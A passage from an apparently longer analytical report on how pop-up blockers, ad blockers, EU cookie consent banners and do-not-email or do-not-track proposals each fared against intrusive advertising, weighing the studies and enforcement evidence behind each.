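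EFF argues that people chose browsers that blocked pop-ups, which forced holdouts such as Microsoft to follow. Competition between browsers probably mattered, but add-ons may have created more pressure. In 2003, Google added a pop-up blocker to its toolbar for Internet Explorer and sent it automatically to everyone who had the toolbar, and Yahoo soon copied the idea. Internet Explorer users could then get pop-up blocking from Microsoft's competitors without changing browsers.

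### Did the blockers do it?

Stanford University's *Dealing with Pop-ups*, a student project, quotes figures from the measurement firm Nielsen//NetRatings for pop-ups as a share of all web ads.

| Month | Pop-ups as a share of web ads |
|---|---|
| December 2001 | 1.4% |
| July 2003 | 8.7% |
| December 2003 | 6.3% |

These numbers are rough, since trade reports at the time quoted the same firm giving 7 per cent for July 2003. A falling share can also reflect faster growth in other kinds of advertising. More important, the peak came a year before Microsoft turned its blocker on for the public, so blocking by default cannot have started the decline.

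Toolbars may have spread pop-up blockers before the Windows update did. Techdirt's *The Changing Face Of Intrusive Online Advertising* (2004) cites a January 2004 study in which 20 to 25 per cent of web users had a blocker. *Surfers Still Hate Pop-up's SHOCK* (MarkJ, 2004) reports that in surveys by the web usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, the figure rose from 26 per cent in April 2003 to 69 per cent in September 2004. The Windows update had been out for only weeks by then, so many of those people must have got a blocker some other way.

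A rival explanation credits Google. *How Text Ads Tamed Ads on the Wild, Wild Web*, a Slashdot post by securitas, quotes a 2005 New York Times column by Randall Stross, who noted that Google had accepted only plain text ads on its search pages since 2000 and thought this had led the industry to retreat from intrusive ads. The advertising market also recovered in 2003, and several publishers and agencies said they would hardly miss pop-ups, which one agency president put at perhaps 5 per cent of its business. With better things to sell, the industry had less reason to fight for them.

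Blocking by default probably explains why pop-ups did not come back. EFF observes that people who turn off their blockers today do not see many pop-ups, because advertisers stopped paying for windows that most people would never see. Default blocking also helped people who had never installed anything, whereas the Do Not Call registry may have pushed calls onto households that did not sign up. The constraint is narrow but has lasted, and every major browser still blocks unrequested windows more than twenty years later.

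### Advertising moves into the page

By October 2004 Rapoza, who ran eWeek magazine's testing labs, was seeing pop-ups again in browsers that were supposed to block them. When a visitor clicked a link, the new scripts opened an extra window along with the page the visitor wanted. The browser detected a click and let both through. Updates to Firefox and the Google Toolbar blocked these windows, but Rapoza expected a long series of new tricks and fixes.

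Advertisers could also avoid pop-up blockers by no longer opening windows. They could use a floating ad, or overlay, which is a box that a script draws over the text inside the page itself. Websites build menus, login forms and photo viewers with the same code, so a browser that refused to draw boxes over text would break much of the web. Checking for a click, the rule that worked against pop-up windows, does not help either, since a site may have good reasons to show such a box without one.

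Advertisers began moving from pop-ups to intrusive ads within the page before pop-up blocking was standard. In January 2004, while Microsoft was still hesitating over whether to block pop-ups by default, the advertising company Unicast was about to launch full-motion, 30-second television commercials on web pages. Advertisers were paying $5 to $30 per thousand impressions for floating ads, with the top of that range matching the price of a pop-up. Holovaty had complained as early as 2002 that large ads in the middle of an article were worse than pop-ups, which at least didn't break up the text. Sites have since adopted overlays for newsletter sign-ups, subscription offers and the cookie banners that privacy law prompted.

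The backlash succeeded completely against windows that nobody asked for, but within about two years the industry had found other ways to cover what people were trying to read.

### How ad blockers recognise an ad

To remove ads from inside a page, an ad blocker has to identify which parts are ads, and it does this mostly by checking where each part comes from. To load a news page, the browser makes dozens of separate requests for text, pictures, scripts and ads, often to computers belonging to other companies. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives the example of a visit to cnn.com that also sends a request to demdex.net, an address that Adobe uses to track people for advertisers.

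An ad blocker is an extension, a small program the user adds to the browser. It has a list of rules, many of which specify an address or a pattern in addresses. Before the browser sends a request, the blocker checks it against the list and cancels it if a rule matches. The ad never loads, so the advertiser usually owes the site nothing. Other rules hide the empty boxes left behind so the page does not look broken.

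Somebody has to write these filter lists and update them as advertisers change addresses. A volunteer started the best-known one, EasyList. *The world wide web faces a life and death challenge*, a commentary from about 2008, describes EasyList and the Adblock Plus software that used it as free "labors of love". Read strictly, Olson's theory of collective action predicts that hardly anybody would do such work, but one enthusiast was enough to supply millions of users.

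A site can defeat blockers that rely on recognising addresses by making its ads look like the rest of the page. Facebook started to disguise its ads in August 2016, and public statements suggested that this might have raised its desktop advertising revenue by nearly 10 per cent.

### How many people block ads?

Estimates of ad blocker use vary widely, and many come from companies with an interest in the answer. Lukic and Papadopoulos cite another source's figure of about 31.5 per cent of internet users worldwide. EFF, which favours ad blocking and repeats a description of it as the biggest boycott in history, gives 26 per cent.

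The best check on such numbers comes from 2015, when two organisations measured ad blocking in the same countries using different methods. PageFair, which sold publishers technology for showing ads that blockers could not stop, worked with Adobe to count how often blockers downloaded updated lists. The research firm ComScore monitored a panel of internet users. The results appear side by side in *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?* (2017), a working paper by the economists Ben Shiller and Joel Waldfogel and PageFair's Johnny Ryan.

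| Country | PageFair and Adobe | ComScore |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 25.5% | 24% |
| United Kingdom | 21.1% | 10% |
| United States | 16% | 9% |
| Spain | 16% | 14% |

PageFair's figures are higher than ComScore's everywhere and about double in Britain. The gap may not reflect bias, because someone who blocks ads on two computers downloads the filter list twice, but PageFair did gain from making the problem look large. Even ComScore's figures understate the effect on websites, because people who block ads spend more time online. In the United States, ComScore found that the 9 per cent of users who blocked ads accounted for 12 per cent of page views.

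Google's extension store gives a more direct count of users for individual products, although the count comes from Google. In August 2024 the store listed more than 34 million Chrome users for uBlock Origin, one of the most thorough blockers. eMarketer's *Chrome's ad-blocker phaseout gives advertisers more visibility* (2026) puts the number at "at least 14 million" in June 2026. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but a large fall would be expected because Google spent much of the time between them turning the extension off.

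### What blocking costs websites

The telemarketers had warned of mass layoffs, and publishers gave similar warnings about ad blocking. In *The effect of ad blocking on website traffic and quality*, Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan (2018) estimate that each additional percentage point of visitors who block ads reduced a site's traffic by 0.67 per cent over 35 months. Sites with more blocking also published fewer words over time, which fits their explanation that lost revenue leads to less content and then to fewer visits.

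They studied 2,574 sites that had installed PageFair's software, which records the share of visitors using a blocker. To measure traffic, they used website popularity rankings from the company Alexa, covering June 2013 to April 2016. They estimated how far a site's rank fell as blocking rose, then converted this into visits using the typical relationship between rank and page views.

If 10 per cent of a site's visitors start using blockers, the site loses 6.7 per cent of its visits over the period, which leaves about 93 of every 100. Ads still appear on 90 per cent of those, so about 84 of the original 100 visits earn the site money, and revenue falls by about 16 per cent.

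Large sites seem to suffer less. For the top fifth of sites by initial rank, the economists could not distinguish the effect on traffic from zero. They explain the difference by how large sites sell advertising. These sites sell much of it directly to advertisers, who buy a promised number of views at perhaps five times the price of the leftover space sold through automated exchanges. Say a site has 100 page views and sells 60 directly at 5 cents each and the other 40 through exchanges at 1 cent each, for a total of $3.40. If visitors block ads on ten views, the site fills its direct orders from the other 90 and loses 10 cents, about 3 per cent of its income. Once visitors block more than 40, each further blocked view costs the site 5 cents.

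The researchers checked whether sites were losing visitors and attracting blockers for the same reason, perhaps because they were getting worse. They found that sites where many people later used blockers were not already declining. These sites gained ground in the first seven months, when blocking was still fairly rare. The theory predicts this, since visitors who no longer see ads have more reason to come and the site has not yet cut its spending. The researchers also made estimates using only the variation in blocking that came from visitors' countries. These were higher but much less precise.

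Ryan's employer stood to profit from the conclusion. The working paper discloses this, and adds that PageFair checked the text for accuracy but did not control the findings, and that the other two economists were not paid for the research. A more serious weakness is that PageFair usually observed each site for only about four months, mostly after the middle of 2015, so the study uses that single measurement as its figure for the growth in blocking since 2013. Rankings are also relative, so if readers left sites where many visitors block ads for other sites, the ranks would move just as they did even if the web as a whole lost no traffic. The study is good evidence that blocking hurts smaller sites where many readers block ads, but much weaker evidence that the web is shrinking.

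It also describes a conflict between private and common interest, the reverse of the one households faced before the Do Not Call registry. Each reader benefits immediately from installing a blocker, but if enough readers do it, they may all end up with less to read. Publishers also harm one another. Ken Fisher, founder of the technology site Ars Technica, said that most people who blocked ads on his site did so because other sites had irritated them.

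### What the industry tried

Some publishers shut out readers who used ad blockers. Bild, the German tabloid, did so in late 2015, and its rank worsened by about 10 per cent relative to comparable sites. When Forbes did the same to some visitors, 58 per cent left rather than switch off the blocker. A publisher that does this alone mostly sends readers to its competitors, so about 20 Swedish publishers planned to do it together throughout August 2016. By September they had not carried out the plan.

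Other companies paid to get their ads past the blockers. Since 2011 Adblock Plus has let some ads through by default under a scheme called Acceptable Ads, which limits their size and position and requires them to be recognisable as ads. Users can turn the exception off. Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, charges the largest participants a share of the revenue they recover, usually 30 per cent, and in February 2015 the Financial Times reported that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were all paying. This gave advertisers a reason to make their ads less annoying. It also meant that the default again benefited the company that set it, since Eyeo made its money by controlling access to people who had installed its product to avoid ads.

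The advertising industry then wrote its own rules. The Coalition for Better Ads, whose founders included Google, Facebook and large advertisers such as Procter & Gamble, asked more than 25,000 people to compare kinds of ads. In 2017 it published the ones they liked least as the Better Ads Standards. The desktop list has four entries: pop-ups (by then the term mainly meant a box inside the page), videos that play automatically with sound, full-page ads with a countdown before the article, and large ads that stay fixed to the screen as the reader scrolls.

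Google enforced the Better Ads Standards through Chrome. From February 2018 the browser removed every ad, including acceptable ones, from sites that kept breaking the standards after a warning. Sites had a strong incentive to comply because they risked losing all their advertising income from Chrome users. Those users did not have to install or enrol in anything. Chrome's filter also blocked overlays that earlier blockers had missed, but only if they were paid ads, since the standards do not cover a site's own newsletter box or a cookie banner.

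Google had both of the motives in Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers, the public interest and private gain. Readers wanted fewer obnoxious ads, and Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, wanted to give them less reason to install blockers that would remove its own ads too. The standards therefore target the most irritating formats but do not restrict tracking. Google was less accommodating on YouTube, which it owns. In 2023, YouTube began blocking videos for viewers who used ad blockers unless they allowed ads or paid for a subscription.

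### Chrome changes its rules for extensions

Google also controls what an extension can do in Chrome, which has about 70 per cent of the world browser market. Every extension includes a file called a manifest, which lists the permissions it needs. Under the older version, Manifest V2, a blocker could inspect each request as the browser made it and decide whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, which Google announced in 2018, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them to each request. Google first limited each extension to 30,000 rules, then relaxed the limit after blocker makers objected.

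Google's stated reason is security. An extension that can see every request can also steal passwords, and some had turned malicious, inserting their own ads or using people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Makers of ad blockers replied that a fixed list would work poorly against new kinds of ads, and that Google had an obvious interest in weaker blockers. Both arguments have merit, and outsiders can't see Google's motives.

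According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome stopped running the older extensions for everyone in July 2025. Users found hidden settings that brought them back. In June 2026 Google started removing those settings too, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker*, and it scheduled the last of the old extensions for removal from its store on 31 August. The extensions affected include the full version of uBlock Origin, whose developer offers a reduced version, uBlock Origin Lite, that follows the new rules.

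The headline of Grush (2026), *Chrome's new rules ruined ad blockers*, overstates the harm to ad blocking on ordinary websites. Lukic and Papadopoulos tested the old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock. Starting in November 2024, they ran ten copies of Chrome side by side: one with no blocker, eight with one version each, and one with all four new versions together. Each copy visited the same 114 websites, accepted cookies so that ads would load, and scrolled down the page. They did this ten times and counted the ads and trackers that each blocker removed.

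The old and new versions of the blockers differed by 0.04 ads per site, far too little to distinguish from chance, and blocked similar numbers of trackers. Both versions of uBlock stopped about 34 trackers on a typical site, compared with about 17 for Adblock Plus, so the choice of blocker mattered much more than the change of rules. The new versions left more empty boxes on the page. Two further samples, of 191 and 185 sites, gave similar results.

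The test has an important gap. It began with 195 sites but dropped those that used measures against ad blockers, redirected visitors or would not load. This was reasonable, since the tools could not count ads properly there, but sites with anti-blocking measures are where a blocker most needs to react on the spot. The test also measured the new versions soon after their makers had rebuilt them, and advertisers have since had time to study the limits.

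People who want the full uBlock Origin can leave Chrome for Firefox, which still supports the older extensions, or for Brave, which has a built-in blocker. Switching means moving passwords and setting up extensions again. eMarketer puts the combined share of Firefox, Brave, DuckDuckGo and other privacy-focused browsers in single digits.

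## Why did worry about online tracking end in cookie banners?

An ad blocker stops trackers only for the people who install one. European lawmakers tried to protect everyone by requiring websites to get visitors' permission before tracking them. Websites responded with the cookie banner, a box that covers part of the page until the visitor clicks "accept" or dismisses it another way.

### How a cookie follows someone from site to site

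A cookie is a small piece of text that a website sends to a visitor's browser, which stores it and sends it back with every later request to the same site. Without cookies or something similar, a web server cannot tell which requests come from the same visitor, so an online shop would lose track of a customer's basket every time the customer opened a new page.

Only the site that issued a cookie can read it. This gives little protection when the issuer is an advertising company with ads on thousands of sites, although advertisers have cited it as proof that cookies are harmless. Suppose someone reads about back pain on a health site that carries the company's ads. The browser fetches an ad from the company's computer, which also sends a cookie containing the number 48213. The next day, the same person looks at mattresses in an online shop that carries the company's ads. The browser requests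 another ad and sends back the same number, usually with the address of the page. Without knowing the person's name, the company can now tell that one person read about back pain and then looked at mattresses, and it can show that person mattress ads on a news site that evening. Its cookie is called a third-party cookie because the company runs neither the health site nor the shop.

Banning all cookies would have stopped this tracking, but it would also have broken shopping baskets and logins. Regulators therefore looked for a rule that would make sites tell people about cookies and ask for their consent.

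### From press alarm to a right to refuse

In *Ban Cookie Banners*, the law professor Klonick (2025) dates public worry about cookies to 1996, when the Financial Times ran a story headed "This Bug in Your PC Is a Smart Cookie". David Whalen, who ran an early information site called Cookie Central, remembered that period as "when the world went nuts". He thought most people knew only that cookies were frightening.

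American efforts to respond failed. Federal agencies wrote reports, Congress held hearings, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sued. In *HTTP Cookies*, Kristol describes how he and other engineers published a technical standard in 1997, met political objections at once, and took until October 2000 to finish a revised version.

Europe already had legal rights to private life and data protection that lawmakers could build on. In 2000 the European Commission proposed a directive on privacy in electronic communications. The proposal did not mention cookies, but a Dutch member of the European Parliament wanted to add them. In October 2001 a committee approved a text, by 23 votes to 14, that banned storing or reading information on anyone's device without their "prior, explicit consent". In its published reasons (European Parliament, 2001), the committee relied on the European Convention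 on Human Rights, treated a person's computer and its contents as part of the private sphere, and cited no complaints or surveys.

The text exempted only storage needed to transmit a communication, so a shop would probably have needed explicit consent to remember a basket. The advertising industry's complaint about that was fair, but it also made implausible claims about the rule's cost. Chapman (2001) reported in the newspaper European Voice that advertisers expected it to cost €302 million a year. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, ran a campaign called "Save our Cookies", and its European president, Meadows-Klue (2002), in *Marketers get a wake-up call from EU cookie legislation*, put the cost to the British advertising industry alone at £187 million. The two sums were almost equal at the exchange rates of the time, so they are probably one estimate in two currencies.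 Meadows-Klue also reported that British advertisers spent £90.2 million online in the first half of 2001, or about £180 million a year, so the rule would have had to cost the industry roughly everything it earned online.

Another of his predictions has held up much better. He warned that asking for consent again and again would produce "waves of interrupting messages".

According to van Daalen (2002), in *Council of the European Union*, the Parliament backed the consent rule on 13 November 2001, but the EU's telecoms ministers rejected it on 6 December. The ministers preferred an opt-out, and the Parliament gave way. Under the 2002 directive, a site had to give visitors clear information about its cookies and a right to refuse them.

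### How consent came back

In 2007 Google bought DoubleClick, the largest ad-tracking network, for $3.1 billion, and Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL bought similar companies. Klonick says these deals drew attention to tracking and pushed the Parliament to look at cookies again. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) instead attributes the Parliament's renewed attention to copyright owners secretly installing anti-piracy software on people's computers. Both may have mattered, but neither account describes a public campaign about cookies.

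The amended directive of 2009 allowed storage only if the user "has given his or her consent". People disagreed about what this meant. ClickZ's *EU Parliament Considers Requiring User Consent for Cookies* reported that Alexander Alvaro, a member of the Parliament, had championed an amendment requiring consent in advance, which IAB Europe opposed. The final text left out the word "prior". An IAB Europe representative told the legal news service Out-Law that implicit consent was therefore enough, though a lawyer quoted in the same article doubted that a court would agree. IAB Europe also argued that a visitor's browser settings could count as consent, according to Research Live's *IAB Europe says nothing to fear from EU cookie rules*. An official addendum said the amendment was not meant to change the existing right to refuse.

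National data protection regulators, meeting as an advisory group called the Article 29 Working Party, declared in 2010 that the directive required clear notice and effective consent. In 2011 they added that consent had to come first. But each country writes its own law to carry out a directive. Britain at first let sites infer consent, while the Netherlands pressed for a strict opt-in. The advertising industry settled on a prominent notice, which became the first generation of cookie banners, and treated anyone who stayed on the site as having agreed. One study that Nouwens and colleagues cite followed websites for four years under these rules. It found that 49 per cent placed cookies before getting consent and that the share of sites breaking the rules did not change.

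The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from 25 May 2018, required consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and given by a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes no longer counted, and withdrawing consent had to be as easy as giving it. Regulators could fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of popular European websites showing a cookie notice rose from 46.1 per cent before the GDPR to 62.1 per cent afterwards. Many companies also showed banners outside Europe, because running one version of a site was cheaper.

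Public worry explains why politicians kept returning to cookies, but it had little influence on the rules they wrote. The Do Not Call registry grew out of specific complaints, whereas European officials were responding to a general unease about being watched, which they interpreted through human rights law. Nobody seems to have asked people whether they wanted to make a decision on every website. A poll on that question in the spring of 2001 or the autumn of 2009 might have led to fewer consent prompts.

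### What the position of a button does to consent

The GDPR required consent but left websites to design the request. Many used dark patterns, designs that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. A banner may have a bright "accept" button and a pale link to the settings, or put the option to refuse on a second page.

Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz and colleagues tested such designs on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, who did not know about the study beforehand. Position alone made a large difference. A box in the bottom left corner drew a response from 37.1 per cent of visitors, compared with 2.9 per cent for a bar across the top, probably because the box covered what people were trying to read.

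The second experiment, with about 36,000 visitors, compared nine designs. Some listed categories of cookie, such as advertising or social media, with a box beside each. The researchers ticked the boxes in advance for one group of visitors and left them empty for another. They compared their results with records of about 3 million decisions from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to websites. The table shows how many of the visitors who made a choice accepted cookies.

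| Data | Boxes empty at the start | Boxes ticked in advance |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot, about 2,000 sites | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The two groups on the shopping site had no reason to differ in their views on privacy, so almost all of the gap comes from the boxes. The Cookiebot comparison is weaker because each site's owner chose its design, but it suggests that the German result was not specific to one shop. Most visitors did not respond to the notice.

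Unticked boxes do not show what people want either. When the researchers offered "accept" and "decline" buttons of equal size, more visitors accepted than declined. Some who accept may not mind tracking much, but would not bother to tick five boxes to allow it. Others misunderstand the question. In a small follow-up survey, 28 of 94 people thought declining would shut them out of the site, and 12 thought the site would track them whatever they clicked. Of 61 people who had clicked the notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them.

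Nouwens and colleagues tested the placement of the "reject" button. They recruited 40 people in the United States, where European banners would not interfere, and gave them a browser extension that added consent requests to the sites they normally visited. Each person answered 32 requests in eight designs. Moving "reject all" off the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or the companies involved on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Blocking the page with the request, rather than putting it in a bar along the edge, made no difference to the answers.

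The sample was only forty people, mostly students, with an average age of 26, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The reason for the effect is probably general, though, because 93 per cent of the time participants never went beyond the first page and so didn't see anything on the second.

### Did regulators make banners better?

In September 2019, more than a year after the GDPR took effect, Nouwens and colleagues collected the designs of 680 banners on popular British websites. Half had no "reject all" button, and 56 per cent had pre-ticked boxes. Only 11.8 per cent met three minimum conditions: a clear act of consent, a refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes. The typical banner that listed its partners named 315 companies. The descriptions of those partners averaged almost 8,000 words, about half an hour's reading for each site.

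Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries for *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, the longest record of what happened next. They followed 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout. In September 2018, 73 of these sites (2.9 per cent) let visitors refuse as well as accept. By September 2024, 760 did (30.7 per cent). Archives miss many banners, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the increase is clear.

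Much of the increase came after fines. In December 2021 the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, penalised Google and Facebook because visitors could not refuse cookies as easily as accept them. Google had to pay €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Google then changed its banner across the EU. The number of French banners with a way to refuse rose by 16 per cent in March 2022 and by a further 22 per cent by September. The regulator had published recommendations in 2020, and its grace period for following them ended in March 2021, but neither event produced a similar jump. (Toubiana works for the CNIL.)

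Advocates also had an effect. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained about 500 sites that used banners from the company OneTrust, and 42 per cent had fixed the problems by August.

Comparing countries gives a less tidy picture.

| Country | Banners with a way to refuse, 2024 | Cookie cases | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 15 | None recorded |
| Spain | 43% | 74 | €37 million |
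| Slovakia | 43% | None recorded | None recorded |
| France | 42% | 43 | €645 million |
| Netherlands | 26% | 14 | €1.2 million |
| Lithuania | 14% | None recorded | None recorded |

Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found that the share of banners with a way to refuse correlated at 0.42 with the number of cases and at 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidance. This suggests that regulators matter but doesn't show that regulators caused the difference. Countries where people care more about privacy may have both stricter regulators and better websites. The samples are also small; the French figure, for instance, is 34 of 81 sites.

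*ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) tracked 2,400 websites for nine months and similarly found that visible "reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common after enforcement, while pre-ticked boxes became 4.8 points less common.

A button to refuse can still be hard to use. Dimova and colleagues counted refusal buttons wherever they appeared, even on a second page, which the experiment with 40 people suggests few visitors see. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an audit of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86 per cent of the banners that offered a refusal used visual tricks to encourage acceptance.

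*Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), a review of research, reports that many sites keep collecting data after a visitor refuses tracking. This is partly because a site often still sends its usual request to advertising companies, marked to show that the visitor refused. The site then relies on each company to discard the data, and the visitor has no way to check whether it does.

### Should Europe abolish the banners?

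Klonick argues that clicking on a banner is a ritual that gives companies the appearance of permission. She says nobody can read the terms, and people who click through dozens of banners a day learn to give in without thinking. She thinks better buttons would not help because the task itself is impossible. She also says banners waste 575 million hours of Europeans' time a year, but that figure comes from a compliance website, which scaled up estimates of how many banners people see and how long they take. It works out to a little over an hour a year for each person in the EU, which is plausible but not a direct measurement.

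Her second argument is that banners regulate an ageing technique. Advertisers can now recognise a device by its combination of settings, fonts and hardware (fingerprinting), or pass data between companies' servers without involving the browser much. She is partly right, but the European rule covers storing or reading any information on a device, so it applies to fingerprinting as well as cookies. Cookies are also still valuable. Google promised in 2020 to remove third-party cookies from Chrome but abandoned the plan in April 2025.

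Klonick argues that banners crowd out reform because politicians can point to them as proof that they have acted, and companies that have paid for compliance systems would rather keep them than learn new ones. She concedes that banners made tracking visible to ordinary people and may have prepared the public for stronger laws. There is little evidence for crowding out. Congress has not passed a general privacy law even though the United States never had a federal banner rule. In Europe, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), research on manipulative banners influenced the Digital Services Act, a later law that restricts dark patterns, but did not lead to a reform of the GDPR itself.

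Defenders of consent mainly argue that regulators have hardly tried it. Lorrie Cranor, who led an early project to let browsers handle privacy choices automatically, agrees in Communications of the ACM that the present system has largely failed. She blames weak legal backing and the lack of automation, and would keep individual choice and also ban the worst uses of data by law.

In July 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, could not justify personalised advertising by pointing to its terms of service. In *Consent as Friction*, Guggenberger argues that if regulators insist on a real choice, with an affordable alternative for people who refuse and a right to withdraw at any time, consent will become so difficult to obtain that personalised advertising stops being profitable. He points to Illinois and Texas, where strict consent rules for biometric data led several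 large technology companies not to launch facial recognition products. He thinks the purpose of such rules is to create this friction, much more than to make people feel in control.

The German experiment supports part of his case. If every site had to start with empty boxes, and almost nobody ticked them, the consent rule would work much like a ban. But regulators would have to enforce it against companies with a great deal to lose. Guggenberger notes that Meta made $170 billion in profit in the years after 2018, and the French fine on Facebook was less than 0.05 per cent of that. Dimova and colleagues add that many regulators lack the resources for such cases, which can take years. Even in France, which has imposed by far the largest fines, fewer than half of the banners in their sample offered a way to refuse.

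So the defence is right that enforcement changes banners, but Klonick is right that better banners have not done much to stop tracking. Her remedy has a serious gap, though, because she wants to abolish the banners before discussing what should replace them, perhaps limits on tracking itself or a single signal from the browser. If the replacement took as long as the original rules did, companies could track people for years without even having to ask. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to reduce the number of banners is more cautious.

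Public anger about online tracking led to a lasting rule and a visible procedure, the cookie banner, but so far it has left tracking largely in place. The banners also put the work on the people the rule was meant to protect, as telemarketers' separate do-not-call lists once did.

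## Why was the do-not-call model hard to copy for email and web tracking?

The success of the phone registry soon made people want similar lists for other intrusions. In December 2003, less than three months after the registry took effect, Congress told the FTC to plan a do-not-email list. In 2007 several privacy and consumer groups asked the agency for a do-not-track list. The FTC never built either list.

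The do-not-call list worked because of features that the telephone system had for other reasons, and email and web tracking each lack some of them. A household has one or two numbers and keeps them for years, so it can register once. Callers pay for their calls, so phone companies record which line to bill, and the FTC could get those records. People also notice a sales call because the phone rings, and they can report it.

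| | Sales calls in 2003 | Email | Web tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would go on the list? | A phone number, usually public already | An address that spammers would pay for | Nothing suitable, since each tracker gives a person a different number |
| Can the government find the sender? | Usually, from billing records | Rarely | Often, since many trackers are known companies |
| Does the person notice? | Yes | Yes | Seldom |

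### Why a do-not-email list would have attracted spam

In *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), a report to Congress, all five FTC commissioners advised against creating the list, mainly because they feared spammers would use it to find working email addresses. Phone companies publish most telephone numbers, and a telemarketer can reach the rest by dialing every possible number in order. Email addresses have no such directory. Spammers can guess them, but most guesses fail, and providers block computers whose mail keeps failing. Addresses known to work are therefore valuable, and one specialist told the agency that they sold for as much as 50 cents each. Even at one cent each, the commissioners calculated, a registry of 300 million addresses would fetch $3 million.

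Keeping the list secret would not have stopped spammers from using it to find working addresses. Under one proposal, marketers would send their mailing lists to the FTC, which would return them with the registered addresses removed. A spammer who submitted 10,000 guesses and got back 9,400 would know that the other 600 were registered and therefore worked. Scrambling the registered addresses mathematically would not have helped, because the spammer could scramble the guesses in the same way and look for matches. Some companies suggested planting decoy addresses, but mail to a decoy would reveal a leak only after it had happened.

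Honest firms would have obeyed a do-not-email list, so the people on it would have received less legitimate marketing and more criminal spam. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, said it would tell its subscribers not to sign up.

The second problem was finding spammers to punish. They sent their mail through other people's infected computers and forged the sender's name. One large internet provider used trap accounts to collect more than 45 million spam messages in 2003. It linked about 2.6 million of them, or 6 per cent, to 271 senders, and gathered enough evidence against 91 to sue them or send them warning letters. Identifying those 91 took its lawyers about 12,100 hours, or 133 hours per spammer. In telephone fraud cases, the FTC could often identify the culprit with at most one legal demand for records.

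The commissioners also noted that only the most sophisticated telemarketers could fake their numbers without help from their phone company. Within a few years that was no longer true, and the do-not-call list then had the same problem as email.

The FTC considered two designs that would not have given marketers individual addresses. Under one, a mail provider could register its whole domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. But providers already banned unsolicited bulk mail, and spammers ignored the bans. Under the other, marketing email would go through a central service that dropped registered recipients without telling the sender who they were. Two of the three computer scientists the agency hired feared that this would clog the email system or give attackers an easy target. The third, Edward Felten of Princeton, thought engineers could avoid both problems but expected spammers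 to bypass the service anyway. He wrote on his blog, Freedom to Tinker (2004), that his report supported the FTC's decision.

Requiring consent in advance would not have made the model work for email either, because a strict opt-in has much the same effect as a weak opt-out when nobody can find the people breaking the rule. Britain began requiring consent for marketing email to individuals in December 2003, when spam made up 54.9 per cent of the country's email, according to the filtering company Brightmail. By April 2004 the figure was 60.1 per cent. Four months of one company's data can't show that the law failed, since spam might have risen faster without it, but the rise is what one would expect if most of the senders were hiding.

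Public pressure was also weaker. The FTC received 7,147 comments on the email registry, about a ninth as many as on the phone registry. Over 6,000 of them were form letters from estate agents who opposed it, and only 797 came from individuals.

### What CAN-SPAM did, and what filters did

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which ordered the study, lets businesses email anyone without asking, but they must not disguise who sent the message or mislead people in the subject line. They must include a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe, and must honor unsubscribe requests within ten business days. The Act also overrode most state spam laws, including a California law that would have required consent from January 2004. Government agencies and internet providers can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients cannot.

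The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 made people opt out of email one company at a time, an approach that had already failed for telephone calls. It was even less useful against spam, because replying to a criminal confirms that the address works. The FTC reported in 2004 that most spammers were ignoring the law. Microsoft, AOL, Yahoo and EarthLink filed six lawsuits under it against 225 defendants but could name only nine of them.

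Mail providers had a better tool in filtering, because it let them refuse a message without knowing who had sent it. In 2004 about 80 per cent of the mail arriving at AOL each day was spam, and some providers told the FTC that they spent most of their anti-spam budgets on filtering because lawsuits were expensive and often fruitless. When it announced the 2004 report, the FTC urged the industry to build a system for verifying where email came from, and it called a meeting on the subject that autumn.

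Engineers did build a system for verifying who sent an email. A domain's owner publishes a list of the computers allowed to send its mail and adds a digital signature to each message. The receiving provider can then reject forgeries and keep a record of how each domain behaves. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to their users to sign their mail and offer a one-click unsubscribe button. The button made it easier for people to use the right to leave a mailing list that CAN-SPAM had already given them.

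Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, though outsiders cannot check the figure. The improvement is clear even so. In 2004 the FTC's commissioners thought spam threatened people's confidence in the internet, and few people would say that now. Like pop-up blockers, spam filters protect everyone by default. They do little about lawful marketing that people merely dislike, though FTC commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour thought that people who wanted none of it could already filter it out. Spammers still send enormous amounts of mail, and email providers pay to stop it.

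### Do Not Track and the quarrel over a default

Trackers are easier to find than spammers, because many are large advertising companies. But to look someone up on a do-not-track list, a website would need an identifier that stayed with that person everywhere, which is what tracking companies want. The 2007 proposal therefore had advertising companies register instead of consumers. The companies would list the addresses of their tracking servers, and people could set their browsers to block them.

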